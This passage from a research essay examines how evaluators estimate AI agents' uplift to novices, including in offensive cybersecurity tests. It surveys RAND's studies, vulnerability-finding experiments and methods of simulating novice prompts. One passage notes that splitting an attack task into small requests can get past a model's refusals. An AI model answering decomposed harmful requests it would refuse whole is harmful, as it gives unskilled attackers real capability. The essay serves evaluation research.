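The first bracket is the proxy bias of the plain prompt, and the second is the real improvement in what novices can do. RAND's studies give only the sum of the two. Suppose the success rate for one of the harder chains rose from 0% in the trial to 100% in the re-test. RAND's observations would then be consistent with a proxy bias of 5 points, if novices with today's agent succeed 95% of the time, or of 60 points, if they succeed 40% of the time.

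Newer models alone could explain much of the change. The AI Security Institute measures progress by the length of the cybersecurity tasks a model can complete by itself, where length is the time a human expert needs. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length, at 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would roughly triple over the eight months from August 2025 to April 2026. No novice operates the models in these tests, so all of this growth comes from the AI.

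*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, 2026) found the same problem in evaluations of coding agents for penetration testing, or trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. Newer models substantially improve results even when the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, stays the same. Dhakal therefore recommends testing a plain agent with the same model before crediting a gain to an agent's design. RAND could similarly separate the model's effect from the interface's by running Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models from the human trial, in Claude Code with the plain prompts. The three missing combinations in the right-hand column would cost little to test because, unlike those in the left-hand column, they don't require recruiting people.

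The interface also matters. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 participants in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges and a chat assistant that offered a choice of models. In parallel, they ran four agent systems on the same challenges, each with three different Claude models. The best of these twelve configurations scored 4,900 of 7,700 possible points for about $96 in fees, enough for second place against the human teams. A difference in model generation might explain the gap in RAND's studies, but it cannot here, because both sides had access to models of the same period. However, picking the best of twelve configurations after the event overstates what a typical agent would have scored, and all the agent systems did about equally badly with the weaker models.

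### Why the operator might not matter

RAND's conclusion may be right even though the decisive combination is missing. A chatbot gives advice that a person has to understand, type in and correct, and any of these steps can go wrong. An agent does the work itself, so if it needs almost nothing from its operator, the operator's skill hardly matters.

Suppose a chatbot user has to carry out 20 independent steps and gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance of getting them all right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With an agent, the same person might only need to install it (which 80% manage), write a usable request (95%) and get past any hung process (90%). The product is about 68%. With these invented figures, most of the remaining loss comes from installation, which requires no knowledge of the field and which a friend could do once.

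Tang and colleagues' findings support this argument. They concluded that poor prompts and missing context often held teams back more than the models' reasoning did, and that agents that wrote their own prompts avoided the problem. As the contest went on, many teams handed whole tasks to the chat assistant. Less expert players often sent the same request repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. An agent that can test its own work depends less on its operator knowing what to ask next.

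The kind of inexperience a novice has also matters. In the same contest, participants with little security knowledge but much experience of using AI achieved competitive scores, whereas those with intermediate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. This may not show that familiarity with AI can replace knowledge of security, because Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by the number of security challenges a participant had previously solved with AI, and someone who has solved more than ten has probably learned some security too.

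A few real people have come close to the missing combination. One is the attacker in the OALABS sessions, who according to Help Net Security often gave only vague prompts, but those logs exist because the attacker had broken into a server. Another is a computer science student who had no hacking experience and co-wrote *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026). Over almost a year she used an agent system called CAI on a series of practice challenges, and the researchers compared her results with reports from 29 people who had attempted some of the same challenges in a national competition. They concluded that the agent made it easier to get started by giving her an overview and some structure, which resembles the onboarding uplift in RAND's trial.

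The student had, however, worked in IT for about six years, so installing an agent would not have daunted her the way it might daunt the hairdresser. She also practised with CAI on other challenges before trying the ones used for comparison. Schachner and Wachter reasonably decided against statistical tests, since they could not estimate an average from one person. The study began at the end of 2024 and used older models than RAND's re-test did.

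A fairly small study could test RAND's claim properly. If operator skill hardly matters, nearly every novice who has the 2026 agent installed should solve the challenges. If all 20 recruited novices solved a challenge, that would rule out, at the 95% confidence level, an underlying success rate below about 83%. Several failures among the first few participants would cast serious doubt on the claim.

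### Evidence that the operator still matters

The best evidence against RAND's reading comes from Claude Code, the product RAND used. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the operator's apparent expertise in the task, from novice to expert. Expertise meant knowledge of the subject of the work, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert when directing the agent to write an accounting script.

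| Outcome | Rated novice | Rated intermediate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests. Anthropic calls a session abandoned if it ended in failure without any code. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions were abandoned, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the person worked in software.

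Some of the gap may come from how Anthropic measured it. The expertise ratings were based on how precisely people gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. If a session goes wrong for some other reason, the operator may look less expert. Verified success also depends partly on the operator's habits, since someone who never runs a test leaves less evidence that the code works. But partial success depends less on such habits, and novices did worse on that measure too, by about 14 points.

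The sessions differ from RAND's re-test in who sets the goal. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and when to consider it done, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. The designer of a capture-the-flag challenge has already set the goal and the test of success. An operator who only has to ask the agent to solve it has few planning decisions to get wrong, while the hairdresser has many. Operator skill may therefore matter little in RAND's challenges but a good deal in ordinary work. A plain prompt that gives an accurate estimate for the challenges could still overstate success with receipts.

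In these data, Claude typically took about five actions per prompt in novice sessions and about twelve in expert sessions. If plain prompts generally lead to shorter stretches of work, a rule that lets the evaluator type "continue" will help a plain script more than an expert one. A typical session had about four exchanges, so a test with one message and no follow-up is shorter than ordinary use.

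### Scripts that contain an expert's plan

Splitting a task into small requests can make each one sound simple. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues split eight offensive cybersecurity tasks into steps. They chose tasks that a "script kiddie", slang for an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's programs, might realistically attempt, and had experts confirm that the steps were feasible. They then tested ten models on the requests. Most produced functionally complete code, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini gave the most usable results.

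The hairdresser's equivalent would be to ask first for the date on each receipt, then for the receipts from one tax year, and then for a list of those that mix salon and family purchases. No single request sounds expert, but whoever wrote them knew which questions to ask, in what order, and that the procedure would work. The test therefore represents a novice who has obtained a good plan, and its success rate is weak evidence about novices who have to work out the plan alone. An evaluator could measure how much the plan helps by giving the same models only the overall goal, in equally plain words, and comparing the results.

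RAND's re-test used much less guidance than this, so its result is better evidence about a novice without a plan. Refusals are another difference, because a model may answer a series of small requests even if it would refuse the whole task.

Che and colleagues also had 38 human novices make 101 attempts at the tasks, either with code that a model had written or with only the internet. Those with the code progressed 0.88 steps further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. The interval excludes zero, so the code probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

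A second analysis pooled the results by task. It estimated the probability that a randomly chosen participant with code does better than a randomly chosen one without it, where 0.5 means no difference. The estimate was 0.59, but the result was inconclusive because the interval, from 0.46 to 0.72, includes 0.5. Che and colleagues attribute this to the small number of tasks. That is plausible, since there were only eight and the estimate, like the first one, was in the direction of a benefit from code. The benefit is therefore fairly well supported for these tasks, but it is uncertain whether similar tasks would show it.

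Among participants who completed tasks both with and without code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Like the 18 and 5 points in RAND's trial, this suggests that weaker people gain more. But if the ranking used people's scores without code, part of the gap would probably have closed anyway, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time.

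Participants in the human study received finished code, so the result shows how far novices get with a model's output, which is narrower than operating an agent. It does not show whether they could have written the requests that produced the code. The study also measured progress by one more step, whereas RAND measured completion of a whole chain, and a person can advance several steps without achieving anything useful.

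### Plain prompts inside expert procedures

The software and procedures around a prompt can also supply skill. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested an unreleased model with a one-paragraph prompt that "essentially amounts to 'Please find a security vulnerability in this program.'" A person with no knowledge of security could have written something similar. The model ran in Claude Code, where it could read the program's source code and try things out.

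Before that, however, the researchers had prepared an isolated copy of each program for the model to work on. They had Claude rate each program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting faults, then started separate agents on different files, beginning with the most promising. When an agent reported a fault, another agent checked whether it was real and important. Professional reviewers examined reports of the most severe faults before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

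Claude did most of the judging in this procedure, but people who knew how such searches usually fail designed it. The ranking saves effort on files that can't contain much of interest, the separate assignments prevent hundreds of agents from finding the same fault, and the final check removes trivial results. A novice who typed the paragraph into an ordinary session would have none of this help. Anthropic could measure how much the help contributes by running the paragraph alone with the same total budget and comparing the results.

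Carlini and colleagues also mention that engineers at Anthropic without formal security training asked the model to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working attack program the next morning. This is closer to the combination missing from RAND's studies, since real people without training in the field were directing a 2026 agent. But as engineers at the company that makes the agent, they knew far more about software and AI than most novices. Carlini and colleagues also don't report the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

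In another exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used models and coding agents to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems. AISI reports that methods involving more human effort, such as building an automated test or having a person work alongside the agent, produced more conclusive and useful results. The operators were specialists looking for faults they could act on, and they had no flag to confirm when they had found one. A script that sent one plain request and accepted the first answer would have missed what the extra human work added.

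## Altering existing task prompts: removing information and rewording

An altered prompt keeps a benchmark's goal and checking program, so the evaluator's main decision is which facts to remove. Removing the facts whose absence does the most damage tests how an agent copes with a bad request. Another option is to remove the facts that people tend to leave out in practice. The choice affects how far the agent's success rate falls. The main studies of each kind did not compare their altered prompts with novices attempting the same tasks.

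### Scoring the facts in a prompt

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline from the company Scale AI that automatically removes the facts whose loss does the most damage. A language model first picks out segments of the prompt that each contain one fact. It labels each one as a goal (what to produce), a constraint (limits, rules and methods), an input (where to find the data) or context (background knowledge, such as jargon or a company's own rules).

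The model then gives each segment two scores, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task would go if the agent used the wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the fact by itself. Together they give a priority:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

Suppose the hairdresser's bookkeeper wrote this benchmark prompt:

> Enter the receipts from the "salon" folder dated 6 April 2025 to 5 April 2026 in a file called expenses.csv, one row per receipt. Leave out any marked F, which are private.

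The model might score it as follows:

| Segment | Label | Criticality | Guessability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File name "expenses.csv" | Goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Receipts marked F are private | Context | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 April 2025 to 5 April 2026 | Constraint | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The "salon" folder | Input | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One row per receipt | Goal | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent can find the folder by looking around and might guess that the hairdresser means the last complete tax year. It cannot guess the file name or the meaning of the letter F, so these two details get the highest priority.

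The pipeline then rewrites the prompt without the chosen segment in one of three ways. "Delete" removes the dates ("Enter the receipts from the 'salon' folder"), "vaguify" replaces them with a vague reference ("the receipts for that year"), and "genericize" replaces them with a general description ("the receipts for the appropriate period"). Removing two segments makes the request harder than removing one. Pu and colleagues deleted one or two segments per prompt for their published benchmark.

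### Sorting altered prompts by what agents do with them

Since the scores are only a language model's predictions, the pipeline also runs agents on each altered prompt, or variant. Each attempt ends with a list of the checks it passed and failed, which Pu and colleagues call its terminal state. They then sort the variants by the number of successful attempts, *c*, and the number of different terminal states, |*S*|:

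- **Outcome-critical:** *c* = 0, so every attempt fails.
- **Divergent:** *c* > 0 and |*S*| > 1, so some attempts succeed and the results vary.
- **Benign:** *c* > 0 and |*S*| = 1, so every attempt succeeds.
- **New task:** *c* = 0 and |*S*| = 1, so every attempt fails in the same way.

As printed, these definitions overlap, because every new task also meets the condition for an outcome-critical variant. The receipts show why the counts alone cannot separate them. Suppose the checking program tests whether the file exists, whether the dates are right and whether the private receipts are missing, and an agent makes three attempts at each variant:

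| Change to the prompt | What the three attempts do | *c* | \|*S*\| | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "one row per receipt" | All pass every check | 3 | 1 | Benign |
| Delete the folder | Two find it, one uses the wrong folder | 2 | 2 | Divergent |
| Replace the dates with "for that year" | Each picks a different wrong year | 0 | 1 | Outcome-critical |
| Delete the dates | All enter the receipts from every year | 0 | 1 | New task |

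In the last two rows, all the attempts fail only the date check, so the terminal states are identical. Pu and colleagues separate such cases with another language model, which reads the altered prompt and the agents' final responses. It decides whether all the attempts reached the same answer and whether that answer completes the request as written. If both are true, the variant is a new task and they discard it. Otherwise it remains outcome-critical.

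Discarding new tasks makes sense in a study of whether agents notice missing information, because a request for all the receipts is clear. But in a simulation of novices it removes a realistic failure, since the hairdresser may well type a clear request for the wrong thing and get exactly that. Of the 233 variants made by deleting segments from tasks in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates office work at a software company, 18 were new tasks.

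### How far success falls

MCP-Atlas is a benchmark in which agents choose and call tools from many connected services. Pu and colleagues measured success as pass@3, the percentage of tasks an agent completes in at least one of three attempts. They tested each variant both without anyone for the agent to ask and with a tool that let it question a simulated user.

| Agent's model | Full prompt | One segment removed | One removed, can ask | Two segments removed | Two removed, can ask |
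|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

Being able to ask the user questions raised Opus 4.5's score by 13.2 points when one segment was missing and by 41.9 points when two were. Pu and colleagues suggest that the user has more to tell the agent when two segments are missing. That explains the larger gain, but not why Opus did better overall with two segments missing (80.6%) than with one (73.7%). An agent may notice missing information more easily when two segments are gone. The difference may also be due to chance or the choice of tasks, because the variants with one and two segments missing came from different tasks and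 the percentages are consistent with groups of only 38 and 62.

The fall from 100% overstates the damage done by altering the prompts. The test included only tasks that Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had each completed at least once in three attempts, which guaranteed their perfect scores on the full prompts. Some of those successes were probably lucky. A second run of the full prompts would likely have produced scores below 100%, making the fall appear smaller.

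The researchers also chose how many variants of each class to include. From 666 candidates they selected 100, of which 50 were outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign. Opus 4.5 completed 14%, 73% and 90% of these groups, respectively, without asking. Its overall score is the average of those figures, weighted by the share of each class:

0.5 × 14% + 0.3 × 73% + 0.2 × 90% ≈ 47%

If the researchers had chosen 20 outcome-critical and 50 benign variants instead, the same results would give about 70%. Neither figure estimates success with novices, because nobody knows how often novices' omissions fall into each class. The scores within each class are more useful because they show that an agent nearly always fails when certain facts are missing, but can often get those facts by asking (Opus's score rose from 14% to 70% on the outcome-critical group).

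Pass@3 raises the scores in all these conditions. If an agent has a 25% chance of success on each attempt, it has a 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but the hairdresser would probably run it only once.

### Why vague wording can hurt more than deletion

On TheAgentCompany, replacing facts with hints did more harm than deleting them, the reverse of what one would expect. Gemini 3 Flash reached 29.6% when the pipeline deleted segments, 27.5% when it used general descriptions and 19.2% when it used vague references. Vague references also led to 173 outcome-critical variants, compared with 146 for deletion.

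Pu and colleagues explain that phrases such as "the file" often lead agents to confidently make a wrong assumption, whereas agents may more easily notice a detail that is missing entirely. In the receipts example, "for that year" implies that the operator and the agent have already agreed on a year, so the agent may choose one and leave out receipts from the others. If the prompt didn't mention a year, the agent might first check the dates in the folder and see that they cover several years. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it would matter most when the agent can ask someone about the missing detail.

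Deletion can also produce sentences that nobody would write. One TheAgentCompany prompt asks for a spreadsheet with a sky-blue header and horizontally centred values. After deletion, one instruction reads "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". A person who had forgotten to mention the alignment would have left out the whole instruction. The odd sentence might alert an agent to a missing fact, or it might lead the agent to waste effort on a meaningless requirement. Evaluators should read the altered prompts before using them, preferably with someone who lacks the specialist's knowledge of the task.

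Novices probably often use vague references in their requests, since a novice like the hairdresser knows which year "that year" is. A test that only deletes facts could therefore make an agent look better than it would if the hairdresser were using it, even though deleting a fact seems harsher than making it vague.

### Two biases in opposite directions

Removing the most critical and least guessable facts is likely to make an agent perform worse than it would with real novices, who do not choose their omissions to cause failure. The hairdresser might forget to say that each receipt needs its own row, which does no harm, but mention that the ones marked F are private, having spent all weekend sorting them.

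The file name in the receipts example is a particularly clear case. It has top priority because the checking program looks for that exact name, but the hairdresser would never think to mention it and would be just as happy with receipts.csv. An agent that used that name would satisfy the hairdresser and fail the test. The filter for new tasks might catch this, but not if the three attempts used different names and the language model counted these as different answers.

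The simulated user inflates the agent's results. In LHAW, this user sees the original prompt, the altered prompt and a list of the missing facts, and is told to supply the exact missing information. An agent that asks which year to use gets the precise dates, whereas a real hairdresser might answer "this year's, I think" or not know when the tax year starts.

Agents also received a warning that the task "may be missing critical information" and that a program would check for exact answers. An ordinary operator who has forgotten something would not give this warning. The gain from asking may therefore come partly from the warning and partly from the replies to the agents' questions, and comparing the two conditions cannot separate these effects.

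The wording around the task affected how many questions agents asked. In a further test, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when told that the user was ready to answer, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive who should rarely be interrupted. The resulting gain in the share of checks passed was 25.6 points with the available user and 16.7 with the busy one.

Even a well-timed question may work less well on a person than on a simulated user. A language model reviewed GPT-5.2's questions and found fault with their quality in 97% of the attempts where GPT-5.2 asked any, mainly because it combined several questions in one message. The simulated user can answer all of them, but a busy person might answer only the first.

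These biases don't necessarily cancel out. How much an agent benefits from the ideal user depends on how often it asks questions, which varied widely. On tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult repairs to real software, GPT-5.2 used the question tool in 81% of attempts and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 used it in 11% of attempts and its score stayed at 79%. Sonnet therefore leads by 10 points when there is no user to ask, but trails by 12 with an ideal user. With real novices, either model could lead, depending on how well the novices answer.

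In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit from asking questions in an altered version of SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark whose tasks people have checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. Interaction improved performance by up to 74% compared with no interaction. This improvement also depends on the user having the missing information and giving it when asked.

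### Using real requests to decide what to remove

The researchers chose the weights in the calculation for Opus 4.5 themselves. Taking the weights from requests that people have written would give a better estimate of ordinary use. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) did this for coding agents. It started with SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents, and kept the first request in each session if it asked the agent to write or repair code. Of the resulting 1,589 messages, 871 were unsuitable, mostly because another program or a language model had written the text. This left 718 requests by people.

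They then compared the information in these requests with that in 1,229 problem descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, which come largely from reports that programmers wrote for other programmers. For a bug, the types of information are the problem, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the fault, the computing environment, and anything else. For a new feature, they are what the user wants, the motivation, and anything else.

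| Share that included... | Real requests | Benchmark descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the problem, with or without other odds and ends | 88% | 7% |
| Desired behaviour (bugs only) | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps to reproduce the fault (bugs only) | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Motivation (features only) | 8.9% | 96.1% |

The real requests were also more often casual in style (87%, compared with 6% of the benchmark descriptions). About half the real requests contained commands such as "fix this", whereas 89% of the benchmark descriptions consisted mainly of statements.

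Kim and colleagues used these findings to build 381 task families, 192 for bugs and 189 for features. The versions within a family share software, a goal and tests, but differ in information or style. A language model sorted the original sentences by type of information and rewrote them in a casual style, leaving code, error messages and file names unchanged. Human reviewers checked samples from each step.

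For the main test, the researchers gave the agent one version from each family. About three-quarters contained only the problem, and the rest also contained miscellaneous information. All seven models did worse than with the original descriptions:

| Agent's model | Original description | Realistic request | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
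| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

The average drop is 6.4 points, or about 14% of the original score. Agents lost more on bugs (9.1 points) than on features (3.7 points). Because of rounding, some changes differ by 0.1 from the difference between the displayed scores.

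The ranking also changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Counting a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least two of three runs, Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between MiMo and Qwen, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 7.3. In the average scores above, the shift is only about 1.5 points, with MiMo moving from 1 point behind Qwen to half a point ahead. The new order is therefore weak evidence that MiMo is better than Qwen for realistic requests. It does suggest that detailed prompts alone are not enough to choose between two closely matched agents.

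### Representative omissions and real users

Scores fell less in RealSWE than in LHAW, even though both used tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. In LHAW, the four models that Pu and colleagues tested scored between 14 and 24 points lower on the altered prompts. But those models started with much higher scores, so they had more points to lose. As a share of the starting score, the average loss was about 20% in LHAW and 14% in RealSWE. The remaining difference is what one would expect if removing facts chosen for their importance does more damage than removing facts people commonly omit, but it is only suggestive because the studies also used different models and ways of counting success.

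RealSWE may still overstate the damage. Its method reproduces how often people leave out each type of information, but not the circumstances in which they do so. A developer who writes "the program crashes when the file is empty" may omit the desired behaviour because any programmer can infer it, but might well describe it if it were unusual. The benchmark removes the desired behaviour from every bug report, even though it starts from detailed reports whose writers had usually thought that behaviour worth stating. To correct for this, researchers would need both real requests and full specifications for the same tasks.

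The fixed mixture in the main test is simpler than real use because it leaves out the 12% of requests that contained more information. This should have little effect on the results for bugs. Desired behaviour was the most helpful type of information in the study and raised scores by about 8 points, but it appeared in only 5.4% of real bug reports. Including it at that rate would raise the average by about 0.4 points. A greater limitation is that the agent receives one message and cannot ask questions, whereas developers in the original sessions could answer the agent, correct it or try again.

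Kim and colleagues also did not sort these developers by skill, and someone who uses a coding agent in a real software project may know a great deal about programming. A developer might type "fix the login" because the rest seems obvious, while a beginner might type the same words because they don't know what else matters. Only the developer could explain what a correct repair would look like. For the hairdresser's field, an evaluator would first have to collect requests from people who don't know accounting.

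### Separating style from information

Kim and colleagues compared versions within a family on four models, so that the style changed while the facts stayed the same. For bugs, the effect of a casual rewrite ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 0.9, with an average of zero. For features, the average was a loss of 1.8 points. None of the eight comparisons was statistically significant.

Style may still have an effect. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on features, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6, so a moderate loss is possible. But the effect had no consistent direction across the models, so casual wording probably explains little of the average drop.

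The researchers then removed one type of information at a time. For bugs, removing miscellaneous information, environment details and steps to reproduce the fault together lowered performance by only 1.8 points on average. Removing the desired behaviour lowered it by 8.0 points, a statistically significant loss for all four models. In further tests, the two DeepSeek models did better when the prompt included the desired behaviour, whatever other information it contained, though a few of those comparisons fell just short of significance.

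When the motivation was removed from feature requests, models lost 3.4 points on average, but most of the evidence came from one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which lost 7.1 points. The other three lost between 1.8 and 2.8 points, and none of those losses was significant. Kim and colleagues suggest that a feature request's problem statement already contains the desired behaviour, so the motivation adds less.

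Deleting information from a prompt can make a task easier. Removing the environment details improved MiMo V2.5's success on bugs by 6.2 points. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) reports a similar effect in programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. It tested ten models and identified 69 problems where changing the prompt consistently raised success for several of them, apparently because parts of the original description hindered the models. The study selected these problems because the changes helped, so they do not show that vague prompts are better on average, but an evaluator cannot assume that every deletion makes a task harder. A long explanation of the hairdresser's filing system, for example, might confuse an agent that needs only the dates.

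### What beginners wrote

Checking whether altered prompts resemble novices' requests requires prompts that novices wrote for tasks with known answers. *StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen et al., 2023) collected 1,749 such prompts from 80 university students who had taken only one programming course. The researchers chose 48 small problems that the students should have been able to solve themselves.

For each problem, a student saw three or four examples of inputs with the correct outputs and had to describe the required function in English. The platform sent the description, without the examples, to Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. It then tested the resulting code and showed the student which tests had failed. The student could revise the description or move on. Each student had about 75 minutes for three practice problems and eight real ones.

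The same model had already solved every problem when given an expert's description. The students succeeded on their first attempt in 187 of 637 cases (29%). Judging by the counts, they eventually solved about 58% of the problems they tried. These figures are a useful record of persistence and giving up, although the time limit must have made some students move on earlier.

The experts' descriptions were selected because they succeeded, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between experts and beginners. It still shows that beginners can know what result they want and fail to describe it well enough. These beginners also had the correct outputs in front of them, which the hairdresser would not.

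A description that succeeded once was not always reliable. Babe and colleagues tested each one 200 times on several models and found that a seemingly clear description could produce at least seven different functions, only some of them correct. A student who got a correct function could reasonably believe the description was good, and researchers who ran each prompt only once would make the same mistake.

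### Vocabulary or missing facts

Beginners' prompts differ from experts' in both vocabulary and content, so we cannot tell from beginners' failures alone which difference matters. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same students' prompts to separate the two effects.

To test the effect of vocabulary, researchers replaced one technical term at a time with a phrase that students use, such as "whole numbers" for "integers", and sometimes replaced informal terms with standard ones. They tried 65 such substitutions on two versions of the language model Llama 3.1. Most effects were small, and correcting the terminology rarely helped a poor prompt, but some wrong words did harm. Calling a list a "set" lowered success because a set is a different kind of data in Python. Asking the program to "print" a result instead of returning it also did harm, because the model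 was then told to write code that does the wrong thing.

To test content, the researchers listed the clues for each problem, which were the facts about what the function should do. In one problem, students had to describe a function that adds up a grocery bill with sales tax. One student explained the calculation correctly but did not mention rounding, and the code failed. It passed after the student added that the result should have no more than two decimal places.

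Students' final descriptions succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. Lucchetti and colleagues write that prompts with missing clues "almost always fail", which is too strong for a 40% success rate. They found that most of the descriptions that succeeded despite a missing clue either included answers that worked only for the test examples or left out something the model could infer.

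The gap between 86% and 40% may also overstate the effect of missing facts. The researchers chose the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts contained, which builds some of the association into the measure. Students who included every clue may also have written better descriptions in other ways. RealSWE supports the conclusion with an experiment that removed information from otherwise identical tasks, but its original requests came from developers and it used different models. Together, the studies make missing information a better explanation than vocabulary for these coding failures.

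The students' revisions show why they had trouble recovering. Some got stuck in cycles, where a new description led back to a failure they had already seen. These students eventually solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for those who avoided cycles. About 90% of the edits within cycles involved descriptions with missing clues, but 75% of the edits only reworded or adjusted existing clues. This resembles the repeated rewording that Shome and colleagues observed with browser agents.

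All this evidence from beginners is old, because the students wrote their prompts in early 2023 for a model that produced one function at a time. Lucchetti and colleagues found in 2024 that the same prompts were still challenging for Llama 3.1, but they did not recruit new students, and there appears to be no later replication with current agents. A modern agent can inspect files, run its own tests and sometimes ask for the missing clue. Students might also write differently to an agent that replies in ordinary language.

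None of these studies tested typing errors separately. RealSWE kept technical names and error messages intact, so its casual rewrites could not include a misspelled file name. In the students' data, writing "aspen" instead of "Aspen" caused some code to fail because the tests required the capital letter. A typing error that changes a fact alters the prompt's information as well as its wording. If the hairdresser types 2015 instead of 2025, the agent may process the wrong decade.

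To resemble the hairdresser's request, an altered prompt mainly has to omit the right facts, and researchers could use the students' data to check fairly easily whether a pipeline can choose them. They could apply LHAW to the experts' descriptions in StudentEval, run the resulting prompts on a current model and compare their success rate with that of the students' first prompts. The difference would be the proxy bias for these coding problems. Researchers could also check whether the pipeline removes the same clues that students left out, such as the rounding in the grocery bill, because two sets of prompts can have the same success rate and fail for different reasons.

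## Language models told to play a novice

A simulated user writes all of the operator's messages, while an altered prompt sets only the first one. The language model playing the user and the instructions it is given determine how vague, confused or impatient the simulated user is.

### The conversation loop in τ-bench

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) set the pattern for several later tests with *τ-bench*, in which an agent serves the customers of an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). A conversation runs as follows:

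1. The evaluator gives a language model, here GPT-4, a written description of a customer. One customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can only do one of these, she prefers whatever saves her the most money. She is in debt, sad and "very brief".
2. The model writes her opening request.
3. The agent consults the shop's rules, reads or changes records with its tools, and replies. The simulated customer sees the reply but not the tool calls.
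4. The simulated customer writes the next message.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the simulated customer sends a stop signal or the agent has taken 30 actions.
6. A program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent's replies contained any facts the customer needed.

The last step works only if every task has exactly one correct result, so Yao and colleagues tried each description with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and rewrote it until they found no ambiguity. If a description didn't mention a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose a different one in each run. This makes the scoring reliable, but it also removes customers who haven't made up their minds. Few shoppers would have decided in advance, as Mei Davis has, what to do if the shop allows only half of their request. If the hairdresser had no view on how to count a mixed receipt,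 the program would have nothing to compare the spreadsheet with.

The loop has an advantage over a script because the simulated customer words the request differently in every run. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop's tasks in a single run, but its chance of completing the same task in all eight of eight runs was below 25%. The agent ran at the lowest randomness setting and the simulated customer did not, so much of this inconsistency probably began with small differences in what the customer typed. But only the wording varies, since Mei Davis wants the same things and is equally well informed about them in every run.

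### What the evaluator has to decide

Anyone who builds such a loop has to choose what information to give the simulator. In τ-bench, it gets the customer's identity, wishes and preferences, along with the conversation so far. An evaluator could also give it the correct answer so that it can recognise a wrong one, but then it would have information that the hairdresser lacks, since she has no correct spreadsheet to compare with the agent's.

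The evaluator also decides how much the simulator reveals in each turn. τ-bench mostly leaves this to the model. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) controls it with two prompts that fit any task. The expert prompt instructs the simulator to give complete and precise information, one step at a time. The non-expert prompt describes a "clueless, casual" user who gives only part of what the agent asks for.

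The stopping rule determines whether the simulated user can give up. In τ-bench, the model playing the user decides when to send the stop signal. Chong and colleagues' instructions let the user stop only when the agent has completed every task, so even the clueless user has to stay until then.

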